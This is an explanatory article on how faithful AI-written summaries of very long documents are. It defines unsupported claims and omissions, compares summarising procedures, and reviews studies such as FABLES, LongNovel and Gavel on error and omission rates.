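# Faithfulness of AI-written summaries of very long documents

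## What a faithful summary of a long document is

A summary is a short text that gives readers the main content of a longer one. People have long written summaries, and language models now write them too. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models. Given a novel, a case file or ten thousand replies to a public consultation, a model returns a page of fluent prose within minutes. Few people who read that page will open the original. Whether they can safely skip it depends on how well the summary matches the document, which researchers call faithfulness.

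Most of these summaries are abstractive, which means the model writes new sentences instead of copying them from the document. These new sentences can get a date, a name or a verdict wrong. Copying keeps the author's wording, though the choice of sentences can still mislead.

The source is the document that the model summarises. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own, so "the council rejected the plan in March by nine votes to four" contains three claims: the rejection, the month and the count. A summary is faithful when it reports what the source says, with the same strength and conditions, whether or not the source is right. An unsupported claim, which much of the literature calls a "hallucination", is a claim in the summary that the source contradicts or does not contain.

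### Faithful and true

A summary's faithfulness depends only on whether it agrees with its source. Suppose a county history gives 1871 as the year a bridge collapsed, but the bridge actually collapsed in 1872. A summary that repeats the 1871 date is faithful despite the error. One that gives 1872 is unfaithful, because it misleads readers about what the historian wrote.

This narrowness has a practical advantage. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that a checker can validate a summary against its source alone, whereas checking the answer to an open question requires an independent record of the facts. But a perfect faithfulness score gives no reason to believe the source.

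Unsupported claims come in two kinds, a distinction that goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The study used 500 BBC news articles (the one printed as an example is under a thousand words) and five one-sentence summaries of each, four from the systems of the time and one from the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators read every article, marked any words in each summary that the article did not support, and labelled each marked stretch as an "intrinsic" or "extrinsic" hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the source. For example, one article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival, and one system turned this into "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds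 material that the source lacks, as when another system gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

Later writers often restate the distinction as one between contradicting the source and adding to it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document about an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contradicts the source, and a sentence about a flood that the document never mentions adds to it. The two versions of the distinction differ slightly. According to Maynez and colleagues, the Goldsmith article leaves open whether Khan had ever been mayor, so "former London mayor" is intrinsic by their definition but doesn't contradict the article. The contradiction test is more practical because a checker can apply it without guessing where the model got its material.

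Researchers have not fully agreed on whether a faithful summary can add true claims that are missing from the document. The journalist's sentence about Goldsmith included the year 2016, which was not in the article. Across the sample, annotators found unsupported words in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, about the same share as for the machines. The BBC sentences introduce their articles, so they often contain facts that the article never repeats. The two groups differed on intrinsic errors, which appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' sentences and in at least 16.9% of each system's. Maynez and colleagues concluded that true additions are acceptable when they make a summary better. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that such additions could improve a summary, but notes that little work had tried to measure them.

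Accepting true additions is reasonable for a one-line news summary but much harder to justify for a long record. If a lawyer reads in the summary of a case file that a witness had been drinking, she needs to know whether the file contains this, because the fact being true won't help her if she cites the file for it. She can't tell from the summary which sentences came from the file and which came from the model's training. The annotators also judged most of the systems' additions to be false. A true addition therefore still counts as unfaithful here, unless the summary marks it as an addition.

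### Precision and coverage

Two fractions express how far a summary falls short. Precision is about what the summary contains:

precision = claims in the summary that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

Coverage is about what it ought to contain:

coverage = important claims of the source that the summary contains ÷ all important claims of the source

If a summary of an inquiry report makes 40 claims and the report supports 38 of them, the summary's precision is 38/40, or 95%. If a careful reader of the whole report lists 120 important claims and finds 30 of them in the summary, its coverage is 30/120, or 25%. The other eight supported claims are accurate but minor. An omission is a missing claim that the summary's purpose required, and coverage falls as omissions increase.

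Neither precision nor coverage means much alone. Maynez and colleagues noted that any score based only on whether the source supports the summary is easy to game, because a document always supports its own first sentence. A model that copied only that sentence would have 100% precision and near-zero coverage. Precision also counts every claim equally, so a wrong middle initial lowers the score as much as a reversed verdict.

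The difficulty with coverage is deciding which claims are important. One common method in the review by Malin and colleagues avoids that decision. It breaks both texts into triples of subject, predicate and object, then calculates precision and recall, where recall is the share of the source's facts that appear in the summary. This can work for a news story, but a summary of a long record has to leave out almost every fact, so recall is near zero whether the summary is good or bad. Somebody therefore has to decide which claims matter, and the answer depends on the summary's purpose. A fire investigation summarised for an insurer should contain different claims from the same investigation summarised for a building regulator, so two honest people can give the same summary different coverage scores.

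### Tokens, context windows and three procedures

A language model processes text in units called tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token may be a single character or a whole short word, long words split into several tokens, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. A common rule of thumb, which Anthropic has also used, is three quarters of a word per token. The rate varies by model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

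The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that a model can handle at once, including its own output. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists windows of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, 100,000 for Claude 2 in July 2023, one million for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and two million for Grok 4.20 in February 2026. It also lists Llama 4 Scout at ten million but leaves it out of its headline figure. The windows of the main commercial models have settled at around one million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives 1 million for all four of its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000, of which the input may fill at most 922,000. Google sets the input limit for the Gemini 3 models at 1,048,576.

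A record of 300,000 words, roughly 600 printed pages, comes to about 400,000 tokens at three quarters of a word each, or 540,000 with the 1.35 multiplier. It fits into any of these windows. Almost no window could have held it in 2023, and researchers devised two ways around the limit that are still in use. Including putting the whole record into the window, there are now three procedures.

In a single pass, the model receives the whole source with the instruction and writes the summary in one go, so every passage is available while it chooses what to include. It may still fail to use some passages because, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

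Hierarchical merging means summarising a document in pieces, then summarising the summaries until one is left. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *BooookScore*. They adapted the method from Wu and colleagues, who had trained GPT-3 specifically for the task, and replaced that training with plain instructions.

1. A program cuts the source into pieces that do not overlap, each ending at the end of a sentence. If the source has L tokens and a piece has C, this gives L/C pieces, rounded up.
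2. The model summarises each piece separately.
3. The model merges a group of neighbouring summaries into one. The group has to be small enough to leave room in the window for the new summary.
4. From the second group on, the model also receives the merged summaries it has already written, as context.
5. The merging repeats, level by level, until one summary covers everything.

Incremental updating keeps one running summary. The model summarises the first piece of the document, then revises that summary to include what is new in each later piece in turn. Whenever the summary grows past a set length, a separate instruction has the model compress it. Chang and colleagues tried this because merging makes the model summarise late pieces without the early ones as context, which is a problem for a novel told out of order.

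The two procedures treat a given sentence very differently, so each produces its own errors. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4, which then had a window of about 8,000 tokens, and cut their books into pieces of 4,096 tokens. At that size the 300,000-word record makes 98 pieces. If the model merges six summaries at a time, the 98 summaries become 17, then 3, then 1, and a claim from anywhere in the record has to be kept through four rounds of selection. With incremental updating, a claim from the first piece has to be kept through 97 revisions, while a claim from the last piece goes through none after it is added.

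Piecemeal procedures are still useful despite million-token windows, because some archives are larger than any window and a single pass can cost more. OpenAI charges double for input on any request to GPT-6 Astra above 272,000 tokens, so processing the whole record in one request costs about $8, while processing it in pieces costs about $4 plus the cost of the intermediate summaries. Users may also not know which procedure is running. According to Anthropic, the Claude apps summarise earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit, and in its Cowork product Claude Sonnet 5 starts doing so at 500,000 tokens, although its window holds a million. Someone who uploads a long file early in a long conversation may therefore get a summary of a summary without having asked for one.

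### What length changes

Summarizing a 300,000-word document in 1,000 words compresses it 300 to 1, while a 300-word abstract of a 6,000-word paper compresses it 20 to 1. At 300 to 1, each 500-word page gets fewer than two words of the summary. If the document makes one claim in every ten words, it contains 30,000 claims, and a summary written at the same density has room for 100. If 500 of the 30,000 are important, the summary can cover at most 20% of them, however well the model chooses. The summary has to leave out nearly everything, including much that matters to somebody, and the choice of what to keep shapes the reader's picture more than it would in a summary of a short article.

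The other change is that nobody checks the summary against the record, because the people who need the summary don't have time to read the record. Eliav uses an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for adults reading English non-fiction, taken from a meta-analysis of 190 studies. At that speed, the summary takes about four minutes to read and the record takes 21 hours.

A reader can confirm that the record supports a claim by finding one passage, which is quick if the claim has a page reference. To establish that the record does not support the claim, she has to rule out every other passage. Omissions are even harder to find, because nothing in the summary shows what is missing. A reader who spot-checks ten claims and finds all ten in the record has therefore learned something about the summary's precision but almost nothing about its coverage.

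Researchers, like readers, have trouble checking summaries against very long sources. Chang and colleagues summarised 100 recent books that averaged 190,000 tokens, but chose not to score faithfulness directly because the books were too long for existing methods. Their annotators read only the summaries, spending about half an hour on each, and marked whatever confused them. Reading the books too would have taken one person about ten hours per book, or a thousand hours in all. Much of the evidence on faithfulness therefore comes from short texts, like the BBC articles above, and applying it to a 600-page record requires inference. There are reasons to expect long documents to be harder, but the rates found on short ones can't be applied to them directly.

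### An argument to summarise

Errors of fact are the easy cases. Arguments are harder, because their conclusions lean on conditions and degrees of confidence that take up few words. Here is an invented one. Imagine a long essay on the ethics of eating fish, in which the author defends six statements:

1. Causing serious suffering needs a strong justification.
2. Fish probably feel pain, though the evidence is disputed.
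3. Most people in rich countries can eat well without fish.
4. So most of them have some reason to stop eating fish, though perhaps no duty.
5. This does not apply to people who depend on fishing to live.
6. If wild fish would otherwise die as painfully, the argument loses much of its force.

The first three statements are premises, and the fourth is the conclusion the author draws from them, in deliberately mild terms. The fifth makes an exception. The sixth is about fish that nobody catches. If a fish would otherwise die just as painfully from disease or a predator, catching it replaces one painful death with another, and the suffering that people must justify under statement 1 is mostly not extra.

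The definitions apply to this essay as they would to an inquiry report. A summary that contains statement 2 is faithful, even though a biologist convinced that fish feel nothing will think the statement mistaken. "Fish feel no pain" would contradict the essay, and "Farmed salmon often suffer from sea lice" would add a claim the essay doesn't make, whether or not it is true. A summary that repeats statements 1 to 4 word for word has a precision of 100% and, if all six statements count as important, a coverage of 67% (four of six). But someone who fishes for a living could read that summary and think the conclusion applies to her.

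## Statements the source does not support

A summary of the fish essay can mislead by leaving out an exception, as in the last example, or by adding a claim. Suppose the summary ends with the sentence "The author calls for a ban on commercial fishing." None of the six statements is about the law, and the author's conclusion does not even claim a duty, so the essay does not support that sentence.

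The essay's argument supports a ban only with an added premise, that governments should forbid whatever people have some reason to avoid, and the author never defends it. A general ban would also cover people who depend on fishing to live, whom statement 5 exempts. The sentence is still easy to believe because it is about fishing and, like the essay, is critical of it.

### Kinds of unsupported claim

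Researchers sort unsupported claims in different ways. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, lists ten categories, and *LongNovel* (2026), a test set built from summaries of long novels, lists eight. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the failed claims in book summaries by what each claim is about. Apart from simple errors in numbers or names, these lists mostly contain invented details, wrong attributions, wrong links of cause or time, and inferences presented as something the source states.

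An invented detail has no basis in the source. One summary of R. F. Kuang's novel *Yellowface* had a mother confronting the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, a scene that isn't in the book. Some inventions come from text outside the story. Kim and colleagues gave the models whole e-books, including the author biographies and acknowledgements. One model wrote about the themes of a digital age, apparently because the last pages listed the author's social media accounts, and an annotator objected that the story isn't set in the modern world. This extra material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries from four of the five models, but none from the fifth. The same thing could happen with the covering letters and distribution lists in case files and inquiry reports, though the study didn't test this.

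Wrong attribution means crediting one person's words or actions to another. In a Chinese novel used for *LongNovel*, a first-person narrator kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years, but a faulty summary attributes the kneeling to Su Qin, a character who appears only in a later chapter. In a summary of a case file, the equivalent error would be to attribute one witness's evidence to another.

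A summary can link real events in ways the source does not, by giving the wrong cause or the wrong order. One summary in FABLES said a man became a murder suspect because the killings were meticulous. In the book, he is a suspect because he had been abusive to his former girlfriend. Both kinds of error are hard to spot because each event, checked separately, is in the source.

Inference is the hardest kind of unsupported statement to judge, since any summary of a long text has to generalise. If a council rejected a plan by nine votes to four, "most councillors opposed the plan" follows from the record and counts as supported. An annotator for FABLES rejected a claim that one character "stirs up tensions" with a palace servant, because the scene showed only a third character being protective of a fourth. The summary had added a motive and presented it as part of the plot.

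*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses the label "Out-Dependent" for sentences that the document does not directly support but that can be verified by combining it with outside knowledge. Annotators cited a reliable web page for each one. The label is useful for repairing a summary, but an Out-Dependent sentence is still an addition to the source. The fish ban would not qualify for the label, because no encyclopedia could show that this author wants a ban.

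### Book summaries checked by people who had read the books

Chang and colleagues had avoided scoring faithfulness because reading the books would have taken too long. Kim and colleagues, an overlapping team, solved this by hiring people who had already read the books. They recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and bought 26 of the books these readers listed. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens and ranged from 50,000 to 244,000. All but one were fiction, and nearly all came out in 2023 or 2024, which made it less likely that the models had learned the plots in training.

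Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging in February 2024. The summaries averaged about 600 tokens, and GPT-4 then split them into 3,158 separate claims. Each annotator judged all five summaries of a book in random order, with a searchable copy of the text open, and quoted evidence where possible. Annotators spent about 11 hours on each book and were paid $200 for it. The whole study cost $5,200.

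Annotators could label a claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims under each label, along with the size of the pieces the researchers cut the books into.

| Model | Tokens per piece | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
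| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

Claude 3 Opus averaged 23 claims per summary, of which about two were not fully supported. Mixtral, an open model, averaged 27, of which eight or nine were not fully supported. Only four summaries in the study had every claim rated faithful, and Claude 3 Opus wrote none of them, although it was the best model on average. The figures for Claude 3 Opus cover 24 books because it declined to merge the partial summaries of the other two.

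These percentages are somewhat uncertain. The model and the piece size changed together, and merging pieces can add errors, so the table can't show whether a higher percentage came from a better model or from fewer merges. The labels also depend on the annotator. For two books, a second annotator agreed with the first on 91.3% of 115 claims. They disagreed on about ten, or 9%, which is as large as the share of Claude 3 Opus's claims that were not labeled faithful. Claude 3 Opus's lead over the other models is wide enough to remain despite such disagreements, but its true rate could be a few points above or below 91%.

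Of the 205 unfaithful claims examined closely, 38.6% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, for example by saying that a father was pressuring his son to join the family business when he was bribing people to get the son his dream job. Another 31.5% were about events. Causes and effects accounted for 11.2%, as did broad claims about the book, such as calling a mostly linear story non-linear. The remaining 7.5% were about what a character thought or felt. People checking a text tend to look for wrong names and dates, but most of these errors were of other kinds.

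They also recorded how a reader could tell a claim was wrong. The book directly contradicted 36.8% of the wrong claims. For 50.2%, the reader had to infer the error from what the book contained. Another 7.2% depended on interpretation, and 5.7% required information from outside the book, as when a summary called the second novel in a series the first.

The annotators also wrote a general comment on each summary, and Kim and colleagues sorted the omissions noted in these comments into five types: characters, events, details, relationships and themes. Annotators reported omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and up to 84.6% of the other models' summaries. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries lacked a key event. These are probably undercounts, because nobody asked the annotators for a complete list.

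### Later measurements

The makers of these models have since replaced them several times, so the 2024 rates are out of date. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5). The source documents included serialised Chinese web novels, which they describe as long, and European Union laws in 24 languages. In one test, four automatic methods split each summary into claims, and GPT-5.4 checked every claim against the source alone.

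On the novels, the checker found support for 77% to 79% of the models' claims and 84% of the professional writers' claims. On the EU laws, it found support for 78% to 80% of the models' claims and 85% of the professionals'. Even the professionals scored well below 100%, so either they added a good deal of material or the checker often missed support that was there. The models' scores therefore do not mean that current models invent a fifth of what they write. The gap of roughly six points between humans and models is more informative than either score alone.

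The usual order was reversed for research papers summarised as news stories, where the human score of 69% was below the models' 72% to 75%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to background that science writers add for general readers. The human score recovered when the checker could also use the web. Maynez and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with the first sentences of BBC articles.

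Liu and colleagues also split the research papers into three groups by length. Model judges, which are language models prompted to grade a text, rated human summaries as more faithful than the models' summaries by 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest papers and by 0.57 for the longest. This is consistent with length hurting faithfulness, but the longest documents were still research papers, so the trend may not extend to a 600-page record.

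*LongNovel*'s sources run to 100,000 tokens, but it doesn't measure how often models make errors. The closest evidence on how errors change with length in long records comes from *Gavel* (2026), which tested twelve models on summaries of legal cases in five length groups and scored each summary against a checklist of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision, the share of its included items that were correct, was 63.4% on the shortest cases and 68.1% on the longest. Its recall, the share of expected items that it included, fell from 63.6% to 47.9%. The open model GPT-oss 20B showed the same pattern. In this test, longer cases led to more omissions but not to more wrong items. However, the score ignores anything that isn't on the checklist, so it could easily miss a wrong motive or a false causal claim.

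Summaries of short records can also contain many unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of single clinical trial records, with 51 annotated pairs. On a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), the summaries averaged 1.55 for unsupported claims, by far the lowest score among six dimensions, and 2.73 for accuracy in reporting statistics. So the models mostly copied the trial's numbers correctly but added statements that annotators could not trace to the record.

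Two tests of question answering use longer texts. They asked models about things the documents never mention and counted how often the models made up an answer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 7 of 35 models made up answers less than 10% of the time at 32,000 tokens, even under their best settings, and 5 of 26 did so at 128,000. The rate rose with length for most models, but a few did better on the longer texts. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), which used texts of up to 200,000 tokens, reports a similar pattern, with GLM-4.6's rate rising from 10.2% to 78.6% as the texts grew.

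Requests for summaries don't usually ask about something that isn't in the document, so these rates don't carry over directly. They could matter when an organisation uses a template. If a report records no dissent, a "Dissenting views" heading in the template works much like a question about something that isn't there.

A limited search in October 2026 found no error rate for 2026 models' summaries of sources above 100,000 tokens. The best evidence from human readers for sources that long is still FABLES, which tested models from early 2024.

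### How well models find the errors

Other models might be able to check long summaries if people can't do so at scale. Kim and colleagues tested this on 723 claims from seven of the books in their study, each under 125,000 tokens. Annotators had rated 69 claims unfaithful and the rest faithful. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the checker catches most of the unfaithful claims and raises few false alarms.

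With no text from the book, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.17 at detecting unfaithful claims. Its score rose to 0.25 with five short passages picked out by a keyword search, 0.26 with the annotators' own quotations, and 0.39 with the entire book. Claude 3 Opus with the entire book scored highest, at 0.58, which the researchers judged too low to rely on. It caught none of the few errors in summaries it had written itself.

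*LongNovel* shows how much this has improved. Its 600 test summaries cover passages of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens from Chinese novels and English books, and half of the summaries at each length are faulty. Some of the faulty summaries are real failures by GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 judged these models' summaries separately, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision. The researchers produced the other faulty summaries, 156 of the 300 by the published counts, by having models rewrite accurate human summaries to contain chosen types of error. Two researchers then checked 204 of the test summaries by hand.

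The detecting model receives the source and one summary and scores how well they agree. The next table gives its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries it catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detecting model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
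| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8% | 59.8% | 54.7% | 51.7% |

*LongNovel* reports that models generally judge summaries less accurately as length increases. This holds for the older and smaller models, but DeepSeek-v4-flash shows no decline. There are only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths, so the margins of error are wide. GPT-5.2's true accuracy at 100,000 tokens could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 82%, a range that includes its score at 16,000. DeepSeek-v3 has the clearest decline, because it approves more faulty summaries at longer lengths. At 100,000 tokens it passed 98% of the sound summaries and caught only 36% of the faulty ones, down from 58% at 16,000.

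Some kinds of error are much harder to catch than others. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. Wrong causes were also among the hardest errors for every model to catch.

The best detector's score of 83% probably overstates how well it would do in practice. Planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, and the models that produced the natural ones are older or smaller than those people now use. Models also labelled the natural errors first, so an error that all three judges missed could count as sound unless it was in the portion that people checked. Summaries that score 3 or more out of 5 also count as sound, so a summary with one modest error can pass.

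### Why length makes checking harder

A checker can catch many of the errors above only by comparing two or more passages, which can be far apart in a long source. To reject the claim about Su Qin, for example, the checker has to notice in a later chapter that he is a new character and remember that someone else was telling the earlier story.

When a claim depends on two passages together, the search grows much faster than the text. A 6,000-word paper divided into 500-word passages has 12 passages, which make 66 possible pairs. The 300,000-word record has 600 passages, which make 179,700 pairs. The record is 50 times longer but has about 2,700 times as many pairs. Checkers use names, headings and memory to narrow the search instead of checking every pair, so they can miss the pair that matters.

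DeepSeek-v4 made this mistake with a source of only about 16,000 tokens. In the novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion, while a separate army of 70,000 has already left for another war. In the summary, he puts down the rebellion with 70,000 troops. Both numbers are in the source, so the wrong one looks familiar, and DeepSeek-v4 gave the summary full marks.

Searching for relevant passages and showing the checker only those doesn't solve the problem. In FABLES, quotations chosen by people who knew the book were less useful to GPT-4 Turbo than the whole text. The quotations often had pronouns where the claims had names, and didn't show who the pronouns referred to. *LongNovel* split each summary into small pieces and compared each piece with nearby text. GPT-5.2 gained a point or two from this, but DeepSeek-v3 became useless at 100,000 tokens. It rejected 92% of the sound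 summaries at that length, because one wrongly rejected piece failed the whole summary. A checker that wrongly rejects one piece in twenty would fail about 64% of sound summaries that have twenty pieces.

Some claims can't be traced to a specific passage. An annotator for FABLES could tell at once whether a book dealt with the scars of colonialism but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another wrote that the only accurate citation for a claim about style would be the whole book. Annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* found that locating evidence was the most time-consuming part of their work.

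Suppose a 300-page book reports on page 212 that a campaign group wants to ban commercial fishing, and a summary says the author wants the ban. A checker who searches for "ban" will find the passage and may well mark the summary's claim as supported. To catch the mistake, she has to notice that the proposal is the campaigners', then make sure the author doesn't endorse it anywhere else in the book.

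## Content the summary leaves out

A checker can question the made-up fishing ban because it appears in the summary, but an omission leaves her nothing to look up. The annotators for FABLES found that omissions are common. To count them properly, someone must first decide what the summary should have contained.

### When leaving something out is an error

Every summary of a long document leaves out nearly all of it, so leaving something out isn't an error in itself. A missing claim counts as an omission when the source contains it, the reader needs it for her purpose, and she can't work it out from the rest of the summary. Someone who reads that a plan lost by nine votes to four can work out that thirteen councillors voted, so the missing total isn't an omission. The missing names of the nine are an omission for a journalist writing about the councillors, but not for a builder who wants to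 know whether the plan passed.

The definition is harder to apply to long documents. If a document has 500 important claims and the summary has room for 100, it makes little sense to blame the model for leaving out the other 400. It is fairer to criticize the summary for omitting a particular claim while including a less important one. If the reader needs all 500, the requested summary was too short.

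Nobody has an agreed way to decide which claims a reader needs. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, accept that no one can draw up a definite set of facts that an answer should contain. They make the problem manageable by fixing a question and a set of texts, and assuming that the texts hold everything needed to answer it. In their most detailed method, a model splits the texts into small statements, rates each one's relevance to the question and throws out those below a cut-off. The score is then a simple fraction:

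comprehensiveness = relevant statements that the answer covers ÷ all relevant statements

Researchers tried three ways of finding statements that an answer left out, which could include conflicting views. One compared statements in pairs, and another turned the texts into questions and compared the answers. The simplest gave a model all the material at once and asked what was missing. On 50 samples that the researchers checked by hand, the output was fully correct 48% of the time for pairs, 66% for questions and 88% for the simple request. The test used answers to single questions from a few background texts, so the 88% is weak evidence of how well the simple request would work on a 600-page record.

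This is hard to use on summaries for two reasons. First, a request for a summary seldom comes with a question that narrows down what is relevant. Second, the methods that compare statements or answers count a statement as covered only if something in the answer implies it. "Most primary schools did well" doesn't imply "nearly three quarters of primary schools did well", so the general version doesn't cover the specific one. Any summary of a long source has to generalise, and it would lose marks each time it does so.

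To decide which content is important, evaluators may use an expert's summary, a checklist, the part a passage plays in an argument, or the past habits of specialists.

### An expert's summary and a checklist

*Gavel*, the source of the earlier figures on legal cases, uses an expert's summary and a checklist. Its sources are court documents from US civil rights cases, each of which can include dozens of filings. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse publishes such cases online with summaries by legal experts, who spend one to four hours on each. The researchers had the twelve models summarise 100 cases, 20 at each of five lengths from about 32,000 to about 512,000 tokens. Plaintiffs filed 83 of the cases in 2025, which makes those cases less likely to be in the models' training data.

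The checklist has 26 items that experts designed for an earlier test. The items include the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. The models' instructions defined each item.

1. A model extracts every checklist item from the expert's summary and from the summary under test, along with the words that support it.
2. A model compares the two versions of each item. An item with a single value, such as the judge's name, scores 1 if the versions match, 0.5 if one contains the other and 0 if they differ. For lists, such as important filings, it matches the entries one by one.
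3. The program pools all the entries and calculates precision and recall.

Pooling gives more weight to categories with more items. If a case has twelve filings and one settlement term, the filings together count twelve times as much as the settlement term, although the settlement may be what most readers want to know about.

The scoring also never checks entries against the court documents, so an accurate entry that the expert left out lowers precision as much as an invented one. *Gavel* prints an example about a Palestinian woman in immigration detention. The expert's summary stops at July 1, 2025, before the district judge had ruled on whether to release her. The summaries by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both include the judge's July 16 ruling, which this method counts as an error. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision of 63% to 68% does not mean that a third of its items were false.

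The table gives recall against the expert's entries for seven of the models on the shortest and longest cases, and the average length of each model's summaries.

| Writer | Window (tokens) | Recall, 32,000-token cases | Recall, 512,000-token cases | Words, 32,000-token cases | Words, 512,000-token cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 million | 64.6% | 50.7% | 543 | 536 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 63.6% | 47.9% | 405 | 560 |
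| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 57.5% | 39.8% | 584 | 767 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | 62.6% | 50.7% | 960 | 840 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 63.3% | 41.9% | 614 | 779 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 128,000 | 58.9% | 37.2% | 363 | 379 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128,000 | 50.2% | 24.1% | 273 | 268 |
| Experts | | | | 470 | 1,339 |

Part of the drop in recall comes from missing text. When a case was too long for a model's context window, the researchers cut the end off each document, so Gemma 3 27B received at most a quarter of the text in the longest cases. The three models with million-token windows received all of it, but their recall still fell by 14 to 18 points.

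The experts wrote nearly three times as much about the longest cases as about the shortest, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote slightly less about the longest. Assuming three quarters of a word per token, the experts compressed the longest cases about 290 to 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compressed them about 690 to 1. The models would probably have covered more if they had written more. However, longer summaries from the commercial models did not score better overall (correlation −0.11). This correlation mixes short and long cases, so it could hide a benefit of writing more about the same case.

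The models did best on facts that have one value and appear throughout the record. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date and 0.80 on the judge's name, but only 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three items about settlements. The top five models all scored below 0.2 on related cases, settlements and monitoring (reports by court-appointed monitors who check that a defendant complies). A summary that omits the settlement leaves out how the dispute ended. However, only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the settlement scores rest on very few examples.

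The researchers also had a model read each case in pieces and keep a running answer for each checklist item. The recall of these answers was 28 points higher on average than that of the top five models' summaries, 37 points higher on settlements and 46 points higher on related cases. However, the answers had no length limit, and wrong entries carried over from piece to piece. The result suggests that the models could recognise a settlement when a prompt asked about settlements, but left it out when selecting content for a 500-word summary.

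A checklist also misses whatever its designers didn't foresee. In 78% of the experts' summaries, the researchers found facts that fit none of the 26 items, such as "The case is closed." There were about seven per summary. The best model scored only 17 out of 100 for agreement with the experts on which unlisted facts to include.

The scores are rough because a model extracts the items from each summary. When people extracted items from the same summary, their agreement with each other scored 83.6 on the 100-point checklist scale, while GPT-5's agreement with people scored 72.2. A summary as good as the expert's would probably score well below 100. The drops in score with length are more reliable than the scores themselves, since the same scorer graded every group.

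### The part a passage plays in an argument

A summary of a court opinion can get the names and dates right but leave out the reasons for the decision. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) define importance by argument role, meaning a sentence's function in the reasoning. In their 1,049 Canadian court opinions, the roles are issues (legal questions), conclusions (the rulings on them), and reasons (the justifications for the rulings). In their 40 computer graphics papers, the roles are the paper's own claims, background claims from earlier research, and data.

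GPT-4o splits each important argument into single facts. A model judge then labels each fact as covered by the summary, missing from it or misstated in it. Two formulas turn the labels into scores:

coverage of one argument = its facts that the summary states correctly ÷ all its facts

coverage of the summary = the average of these scores over all important arguments

Suppose a ruling contains four facts and the only reason for it contains one. A summary that includes three of the ruling's facts but omits the reason scores 0.75 on the ruling and 0 on the reason, for an average of 0.375. Counting all five facts equally would give three out of five, or 0.6. The average is lower because it gives the one-fact reason as much weight as the four-fact ruling.

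The eight models were small open ones, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). On the full set of court opinions, the best of them scored 0.725 and the experts' summaries 0.982. The experts had an advantage because an argument counted as important if their own summaries included it. For the papers, the important arguments came from the sentences that people had given the highest relevance rating. There the human summaries scored only 0.81 to 0.84, depending on the judge, so they missed about a sixth of what other people thought most relevant. The best model came within 0.04 of them.

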